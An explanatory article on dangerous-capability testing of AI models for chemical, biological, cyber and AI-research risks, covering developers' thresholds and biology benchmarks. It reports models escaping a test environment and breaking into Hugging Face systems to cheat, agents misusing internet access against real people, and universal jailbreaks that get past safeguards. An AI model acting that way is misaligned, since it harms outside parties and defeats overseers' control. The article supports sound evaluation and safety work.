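# Dangerous-capability tests for AI (CBRN, cyber and AI research) and their use in reviewing research before publication

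## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and what it can hold back

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The tests focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out by itself. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests and use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. Researchers have also proposed a similar check on scientific papers, methods and datasets before publication, but this remains mostly a proposal.

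The practice began with pilots in 2023 and 2024. In early 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, access to GPT-4 before its release. The centre tested whether the model could gather money and computing power and copy itself to new machines, and found it ineffective at these tasks. In March 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a pilot on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. It covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) and a model's reasoning about itself. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

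The British government had started its own tests in November 2023. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 the figure had passed 40%. The pilots' reassuring results therefore come from tests of models far weaker than those of 2026.

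### Dual-use knowledge and the domains under test

Much of the knowledge these tests probe is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. Madhu Sehwag, a research lead at the AI data company Scale AI, gives an example in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*: someone asks a model how to synthesise a protein. The same process can yield a useful material or a harmful one, and nobody can tell from the question which one the person wants. Making the model refuse every such question would block medical and industrial uses as well as harmful ones.

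Skill alone is also a poor guide to danger. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model may explain uranium enrichment well, but its user would still need uranium and the centrifuges to enrich it.

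The four types of CBRN weapon cause harm in different ways. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or other organisms to cause disease, or use toxins that organisms produce. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons explode through a nuclear reaction. Nuclear weapons are physically the hardest to make because they need special materials, large facilities and usually the backing of a state. The AI Security Institute's *Trends Report* lists chemistry and biology among the institute's test domains but has no separate entry for radiological or nuclear weapons.

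Dangerous-capability evaluations cover cyberattacks as well as CBRN weapons because cyberattacks face few physical barriers. They happen entirely on computers, and a model can work directly with the code and networks involved. Developers also train models heavily on programming, where a computer can easily check whether an answer works. CSIS cites both the lack of physical barriers and this training to explain why cyber threats have materialised faster than biological ones.

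AI research differs from the other categories because it harms nobody directly. The concern is that a model that could do the work of the people who build models might make the next generation arrive sooner, along with whatever chemical, biological and cyber abilities it has. Testers and defenders would then have less time to prepare. Some developers use similar procedures to test whether a model could deceive people or undermine human control.

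### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to bring the ability out. Propensity is what it tends to do without being told to. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a released model, such as trained refusals, classifiers that block harmful text, user monitoring, and restricting access to vetted customers. Testing one of these provides little information about the other two.

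An obedient model can be dangerous because it may help a malicious user with a harmful task, while a weak model may break rules constantly without endangering anyone. A model can also have dangerous skills and use them in ways its developer did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

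Britain's AI Security Institute met the same problem in a cyber evaluation, described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers had given AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents misused that access and took sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. The evaluation was designed to measure capability, but it also produced evidence about propensity. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. At the start of October 2026, it announced that it could resume most of the work.

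Safeguards need separate tests because they can hide a capability without removing it. The AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it has tested. Its testers used such an attack to extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Some safeguards have become much harder to beat, though. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

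A capability test can mislead when the model refuses to answer. Naive scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model with strong safeguards appears to lack the knowledge being tested. Testers at the AI Security Institute therefore remove many of the restrictions in the public version, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

Scale AI tested about 30 models on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous dual-use applications. To measure capability, it scored their answers. The models were correct about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale separately checked whether models answered questions they had identified as potentially dual-use, and in most cases they did.

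### From threat model to decision

Five steps make a score useful: a threat model, a capability threshold, a test, an interpretation and a decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives a biological example that covers most of these steps in its overview *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which states who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. For example, the threat model might cover people with only basic technical training who want to make a biological weapon. Experts may judge that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops them. The developer then sets a capability threshold in advance, such as the point at which a model could significantly help people with that background create and deploy a CBRN weapon. The developer commits to adding safeguards or withholding the model if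 it crosses this threshold.

The test can take several forms, and developers usually start with the simpler ones. A developer may compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, it probably presents no greater risk. If it scores higher, testers can examine the suspected bottleneck by checking whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work. They do this with a proxy task, which is harmless but needs the same skills as the harmful one. The most demanding form simulates a large part of the threat scenario with two groups of people, only one of which has the model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much better people do with the model than with the other tools they already have.

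A bottleneck test is reassuring only if the experts have identified the right bottleneck. If there is an easier route to the weapon, a model could fail the test and still help someone build it. A simulation depends much less on identifying the bottleneck, but it needs a realistic scenario and enough participants to distinguish a real effect from chance. All these tests also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability.

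Interpretation turns the score into a judgement about risk. CSIS compares an actor's resources to the rungs of a ladder and the harmful outcome to a gate above it. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs (money, staff, materials and equipment), while a lone novice has few. The same model may supply the laboratory's missing rungs but leave the novice far below the gate, so a single score can support two different conclusions. Whoever interprets the score also has to consider whether the capability helps defenders.

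In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards first, restrict access, withhold the model, or go back for more tests. In practice, developers don't always follow this order, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that they often run several kinds of test in parallel.

### Who runs the tests

Developers run many of the tests themselves, under published frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of its science and technology department, is one of the largest government testing bodies. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in public funding, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which also lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan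 and Singapore. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It receives $10 million a year, had no permanent leader in November 2026, and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still issues guidance, and later that month it asked for comments on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the US government's new term for AI. Outside government, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing team, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, writes tests of biological knowledge, and companies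 such as Scale AI also build tests.

Government testers depend heavily on companies' goodwill. The British institute neither approves nor bans models, and companies give it access before release under voluntary agreements. That access came into doubt in autumn 2026, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House completed its own voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month.

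### What a decision can hold back

A decision to withhold can apply to a whole model or to a single scientific finding. The table lists outputs from easiest to hardest to withdraw once released.

| Output | What the public receives | What withdrawal achieves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model | Answers from a model on computers that the developer controls | The developer can end access or add safeguards, but answers already given stay out |
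| Model weights | The file of numbers that makes up a trained model | Existing copies keep working, beyond the developer's monitoring and repairs |
| Biological design model | A model, trained on sequences or structures, that outputs proteins or genomes instead of text | Existing copies keep working, often on modest hardware |
| Dataset | Measurements, sequences or other records | Copies remain, and models trained on the data keep what they learned |
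| Method with code | A procedure and the program that carries it out | Copies remain, and anyone who understood the method can rewrite the program |
| Paper | An explanation in words, figures and formulas | Readers keep what they learned, and a retraction does not erase it |

The developer keeps control of the model only when access is hosted. If a tester finds a new jailbreak in a hosted model, the developer can fix it for every user that day. The developer can't do this for copies of a model whose weights are public. The AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from such models, and that whoever runs them can switch off additional monitoring. Leaving harmful material out of the training data might prevent the capability from forming. The institute has seen early evidence that this works, but it remains unclear how precisely it can remove harmful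 knowledge without removing other knowledge.

For the other four outputs, the case rests on how copying works rather than on measurements. Taking a file off a website stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect the copies people already have. The lower an output is in the table, the less of the original people need in order to use it. A user of model weights needs the file and a machine that can run it, while a reader may simply remember a paper's main idea. Withdrawal can still slow the spread, particularly if few people have seen the material.

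Wrongly publishing a dataset therefore can't be undone, whereas someone who wrongly withholds it can still publish it later, though the research it would have supported in the meantime is lost. The Frontier Model Forum lists the reversibility of a deployment among the considerations that affect when developers should test. Developers can keep testing a hosted model after release and withdraw it if necessary, but for the other outputs the decisive test has to come before publication.

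Managed access is a middle option between full release and none, in which only vetted people receive the model, dataset or finding, on stated conditions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it to the public because it was concerned that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute received access for testing and published findings six days after the announcement.

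Other developers' releases limit how long holding back a model can help. On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute found that two recent models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company that holds back a model may therefore gain only months before another developer publishes the weights of a comparable one. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders first learn of a capability and when malicious actors put it to practical use. During that time, defenders can repair software and governments can prepare.

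## From threat model to capability threshold

A threat model starts from a feared event and works backwards to something testers can measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers do this for cyberattacks. They identify the worst outcomes by consulting experts and studying past attacks, such as the NotPetya malware of 2017. They then choose an actor, who may be a novice or a state-backed hacking group, and write down the tools, skills and resources this actor already has. Next they list the steps of the attack in order, a sequence that security specialists call a kill chain. Finally, they identify the bottlenecks that stop the actor today and ask which of them an AI model could ease.

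Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down a hospital's computers. The gang can already trick staff into giving up a password, but it can't get from the first computer to the rest of the network. A model that writes more convincing emails would help this gang little, but one that could find a way through the network would provide the skill it lacks. Testers would therefore build a simulated network and measure how far the model gets.

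The choice of actor also affects what a test can reveal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' cyber thresholds mostly concern people with little skill and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may gain less from a model but could do the greatest harm. Developers haven't settled how to compare a little help for many novices with a lot of help for one capable attacker.

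Developers do not set a capability threshold for every harm they fear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for capabilities that the company can measure and that have a plausible path to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Existing tools must also be unable to cause the harm in the same way, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, even though the possible harm is enormous. It treats the area as a research topic because, it argues, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

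### Comparing a model with existing tools

A model adds little risk if its user could have found the same help in a library. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included this idea, called marginal risk, in its voluntary draft guidance AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). According to CSIS's summary of the approach, an evaluation should assess the risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has.

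Suppose 30% of novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help. That figure means little without a comparison group. If 28% of similar novices succeed with a search engine, the model has made little difference, but if only 10% do, it has tripled their success rate.

The result also depends on the date of the comparison. OpenAI measures help for novices against the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed date, developers can see gains that build up over several models. If ten successive models each raise the success rate by 10%, together they multiply it by about 2.6, but each increase looks small when a model is compared only with the one before it.

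A fixed date also has a drawback, because by 2026 an actor could use many other models, and a comparison with 2021 overstates what one more release adds. To make a sensible decision, a developer needs the older baseline to measure how much AI has changed the threat and a comparison with today's tools to measure how much withholding a particular model would achieve.

Developers also use "marginal risk" when comparing themselves with competitors. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a marginal risk analysis is an argument that the company's models add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems already pose. If this argument is a major reason for a decision to proceed, the risk report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly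 dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies could gradually lower their standards together if they measure risk against one another. NIST's question about existing tools doesn't remove this danger, because a competitor's weakly protected model is also an existing tool.

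### Multiplying the steps

An invented example shows why testers look for bottlenecks. An actor must complete four steps, and each number is the chance of success for someone who has completed the earlier ones:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003

Three attempts in a thousand succeed, a rate of 0.003. If a model raises the success rate of the third step from 0.1 to 0.3, the overall rate triples to 0.009. If it raises the success rate of the first step from 0.5 to 0.6, the overall rate rises by only a fifth, to 0.0036. The overall rate changes by the same ratio as the rate for the step, so making the first step certain would only double it, while making the third step certain would multiply it by ten.

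The ratio is also easier to estimate than the total. If each of the four rates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total could range from about 0.0002 to 0.048. Tripling the third rate would still triple the total, provided the model left the other steps unchanged.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can mislead if testers measure each step on a fresh group of volunteers. Suppose half of all actors are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the rest pass each step 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50% at each step, so multiplying gives a 25% chance of passing both. The actual figure is 41%, because most of the people who reach the second step are skilled.

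The example also gives the actor only one try at each step. With three independent tries at the third step, the chance of passing it rises from 10% to about 27%. A model that made each try cheaper or faster could therefore increase the danger, even if it didn't improve the chance of success on any single try.

Focusing on bottlenecks can miss help that is spread across the whole chain. If a model raises the success rate of each of the four steps by a fifth, the overall success rate slightly more than doubles, even though no step has become easy. Simulating a long stretch of the scenario can reveal such help, but it can still miss a different route to the same harm that nobody thought to simulate.

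Even a correct total is only the chance of success per attempt. If a model leads twice as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks doubles even though the 0.003 stays the same. The calculation also does not measure how much harm a successful attack would cause.

### The thresholds now in force

A capability threshold is one of several kinds of limit a developer could set. A limit on the probability and severity of harm would address risk most directly, but the Frontier Model Forum considers such limits hard to apply reliably because future risks are uncertain. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger. Capability thresholds are a compromise and have become the most common kind of threshold for cyber risk.

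The table compares thresholds from three developers. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI uses High for a capability that significantly increases an existing risk and Critical for one that creates a new kind of threat.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Point of comparison |
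|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Replace a scarce world-leading specialist, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a novel weapon as destructive as COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |
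| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | Give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | None stated |
| OpenAI: cyber, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Existing limits on the scale of attacks |
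| OpenAI: cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a broad goal | None stated |
| Google DeepMind: cyber uplift level 1 | Provide enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | None stated |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or plausibly cause AI progress to double in speed | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant AI contributions |
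| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months | The pace of 2024 |

OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing Critical cyber threshold on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had met it.

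Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach before the critical level, so that the company has time to investigate and prepare. Reaching an alert threshold therefore doesn't establish that a model has reached the critical level. The cyber level in the table, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, is about expected harm and doesn't specify an actor or a target. Testers have to supply both to turn it into a test.

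CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry are similar, since both concern existing weapons and people with basic technical training. The higher thresholds differ more. CB-2 concerns a well-funded team that lacks a rare specialist, while OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns an expert who gains a new ability or a system that needs no human. A model could supply the knowledge the team lacks and still be unable to run the production cycle alone.

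Anthropic and OpenAI also measure faster AI research differently. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the baseline speed. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. OpenAI measures progress by new generations of models and requires five times the speed of 2024. If the two baselines were equal, AI that tripled the speed of progress could cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's speed test.

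Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold, but it has one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. These systems have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely. The company expects this threshold to apply first to models used heavily inside AI companies.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic used four main capability thresholds. CBRN-3 covered significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. CBRN-4, added in March 2025, covered substantial help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. AI R&D-4 was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and AI R&D-5 the ability to dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities.

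The current CB-1 threshold still concerns a novice, as CBRN-3 did, but covers only chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 has changed more. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that it previously referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026 Anthropic replaced this with the ability to substitute for world-leading specialists, and described the change as a clarification. The new test is more specific but may also be harder to meet. A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing a missing specialist might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

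The single threshold for automated research is closer to AI R&D-5 than to AI R&D-4, which had become hard to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Removing AI R&D-4 ended the dispute over whether models had crossed it, but also removed a warning point. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it may be sensible to add an earlier or more easily measured threshold.

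The effect of crossing a threshold also changed. The original policy relied on what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level. The current policy pairs each threshold with Anthropic's own plans and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

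### Who decides what is significant

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave room for a developer to decide that its own model falls below the threshold. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum accepts that these words are ambiguous and make companies' results harder to compare. OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance but makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". A group of company leaders reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

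Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The results show that the frameworks give an outsider little to use in proving that a company has broken its own rule. The scores themselves involve subjective judgement, and they measure written commitments rather than how carefully each company tests its models.

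Developers reply that precise rules soon go out of date, and Anthropic's record gives them some support. In October 2024, the company removed details from its first policy, such as using 1% of computing power for elicitation, because new research could make specific methods obsolete. It also dropped its plan to have the board approve evaluations in advance, since its most accurate tests changed too often. Anthropic even had to revise its threshold for automated research twice between April and July 2026. Readers had found that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double progress. Anthropic later decided that the threshold would not apply if AI tools were offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

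This is good evidence against fixing every detail of a test for years, but weaker evidence against stating how much added risk is too much. A developer could treat a threefold rise in novices' chance of success as significant and still replace the tests that estimate it. Amazon has a numerical decision rule for one of its trials, so a company can fix at least part of the judgement beforehand. If a developer stated a number, people could still dispute the choice of actor, the baseline and the margin of error, but outsiders could see what was in dispute.

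An outside reviewer could limit how much developers judge themselves while still allowing the tests to change. Anthropic says third-party oversight would probably be the best way to carry out its industry recommendations. Its own policy requires external review only when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, so crossing CB-1 or CB-2 doesn't by itself require one.

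Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposed common thresholds for the industry in November 2026. They are based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Outsiders could check a model's perplexity if every developer used the same text and method. But perplexity measures general ability, so developers would still need separate tests to find out whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

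## Testing models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks

The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons mostly concern what a person could do with a model's help. Testers still start by testing the model alone, because they can run hundreds of questions quickly and repeat them on every new version. The simplest tests are multiple choice. Harder ones require the model to diagnose a failed experiment, write laboratory instructions or work through a long task with biology software. Tests that are closer to the real threat take longer to build and are harder to grade.

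### Multiple-choice knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) was an early public test of hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it alongside work on unlearning, or making a trained model forget selected knowledge. The test has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The questions each have four possible answers and cover knowledge close to weapons work, but leave out anything too sensitive to publish.

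Testers can score a model on WMDP by giving it each question with the four options and taking the letter, A to D, to which it assigns the highest probability as its answer. The model doesn't have to write anything. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this method to score 13 models with public weights on the chemistry questions. The scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, and the company's own model, Beam, scored 62.4%.

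Random guessing would score 25%, so these figures overstate the share of questions the models can answer without guessing. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, a score of 62.4% means the model can answer about half the questions without guessing, and 78.2% means it can answer about 71%. A model can't refuse when it only has to rank four letters, but it also can't reason before it answers, so the score may underrate models that do better with reasoning.

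A high score on WMDP shows that a model recognises correct answers, but not that it could explain them to a novice, combine them into a plan or notice that a step has gone wrong. The questions are also public, so they may have been in a model's training data. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tracked 27 models on eight biology tests, including WMDP, and found that the best now beat human experts on several of the hardest. Testers have therefore moved towards questions whose answers are difficult to look up.

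### The Virology Capabilities Test

Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and rarely write down. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether a model has this knowledge. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says the test covers practical methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. It leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

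SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience, and on average they had almost six. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither the writers nor the reviewers knew who the others were. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web search and removed the ones the non-experts could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

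A question describes a laboratory scenario, usually followed by four to ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false ones, with no partial credit. Guessing rarely works because four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024.

To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas in which they considered themselves most competent. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they averaged 22.1%, even with internet access. All-or-nothing scoring may account for much of this low figure. If a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time, with independent errors, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22.5%. A model that judges 91% of statements correctly would score about 57%. The experts may therefore know most of the material, and a modest advantage on each statement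 becomes a large gap in the final score.

The table shows how scores have changed. SecureBio tested the models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra. Reflection AI ran the text questions from a July 2026 revision, which has 279 questions in all.

| Who answered | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, on their own specialities | Original, 322 questions | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | Original | 33.6% |
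| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original | 37.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | Original | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before its release, April 2026 | Original | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Original | 55.8% |
| Expert virologists | Revised, 107 text questions | 21.1% |
| Beam | Revised, text only | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | Revised, text only | 56.4% |

Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, because the revised results leave out every question with an image. Models have clearly improved on the original version. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median expert. o3 beat 94% of the experts on the same questions, and SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat all of them.

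SecureBio says the test does not measure how hazardous a model is. It covers only standard techniques that researchers use every day for beneficial work. A high score shows that a model can give specialised advice, which a malicious user could also want, but not that anyone could carry out that advice in a laboratory.

The answer key is also a problem, because it records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio suspects that models score well partly because their training data contains the views of the whole field, which makes them good at finding the consensus. In a few cases, models consistently disagreed with the key. Either the models share an error or the key is wrong, and human experts become less useful for deciding which once models outscore them all. In SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a departing researcher lists this among the most pressing problems in testing.

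One objection to the virology test is that only someone who already knows virology could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but argues that tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the stage where these questions arise. Novices have since taken the test with and without models, and such trials are better evidence on this point than a model's own score.

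Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI sees some value in these sets because they are the only tests whose results outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time. But comparing models with experts on the virology test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. OpenAI's warning level on the test is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded it in 2024.

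### Troubleshooting beyond virology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports three more tests of laboratory knowledge. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests at release. For one of the tests, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to alter several steps. They then introduced an error, described the failed result and asked what had gone wrong. The test has 52 procedures with three questions each, and the model answers in its own words.

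Twelve other scientists took TroubleshootingBench, which uses material that isn't online, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra beat that with 48.4%. On ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about errors in common published procedures, Astra scored 41.4%, below the 80th-percentile expert score of 54%. These results show that one troubleshooting test can't replace another, but not that Astra knows unpublished methods better, since different scientists set the two baselines and the questions differ in difficulty.

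The AI Security Institute found a larger advantage for models on its own troubleshooting questions, which are also open-ended. Human experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored almost 90% higher than the experts. The institute also tested questions with photographs like those a novice might take, such as a dish of bacterial colonies or the reading on an instrument. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on three sets of these questions, and models first overtook them in mid-2025.

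SecureBio has also written a test of 100 text questions about pathogens that experts consider especially worrying. The median expert scores below 31%. All 13 models that Reflection AI tested scored between 48.3% and 61%, with Beam scoring highest. The company still judged that Beam adds an immaterial amount of biological risk, partly because other models with public weights have similar abilities. This marginal-risk argument doesn't establish how much danger those models pose together.

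### How refusals change a score

Testers treat refusals in three ways, and the choice can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Reflection AI counts a refusal on the virology test as a wrong answer. SecureBio often also reports a score that leaves refused questions out. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper limit, which raises Astra's virology score from 55.8% to 63.1%. The gap implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. Leaving those questions out gives a score of about 60%.

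The choice of how to score refusals mattered more on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, a set of 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Astra scored 63.3%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct.

Leaving refused questions out of the score can also mislead. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the dangerous-pathogen test by this measure, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions, and the ones it answered may have been easier. The cleanest solution is to test a version that the developer has trained not to refuse, as OpenAI does for its hardest biological tests.

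SecureBio tests a model's safeguards separately from its capability, using a set of 542 requests. A model should refuse the 398 dangerous requests and answer the 144 harmless ones. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous requests and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Ten of the other models in Reflection AI's comparison refused at most 35.9% of the dangerous requests.

### Writing laboratory protocols

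A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Writing one is closer to real assistance than choosing among statements, because the model has to decide what to include and put the steps in a workable order. The AI Security Institute asks models to write protocols for a procedure with dual-use potential and grades the protocols' feasibility on a ten-point scale. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential part and would fail.

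Language models grade the protocols, so the institute can repeat each task many times. It checked the grades by having some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. They can write one in seconds, while an expert needs several hours, and they can adapt the instructions to the reader's level of knowledge. A high grade doesn't show that a novice could obtain the materials, work cleanly or recover when a step fails.

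SecureBio uses written marking schemes for a test of very rare expertise. The test has 96 questions about research problems, and experts specified what a good answer must include and which errors it must avoid. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% when SecureBio tested it. Reflection AI reports that PhD-level biologists averaged less than 14%. It had three language models grade each answer and took the majority verdict. This method is fast, but if the models tend to make the same grading mistakes, the vote won't reveal them.

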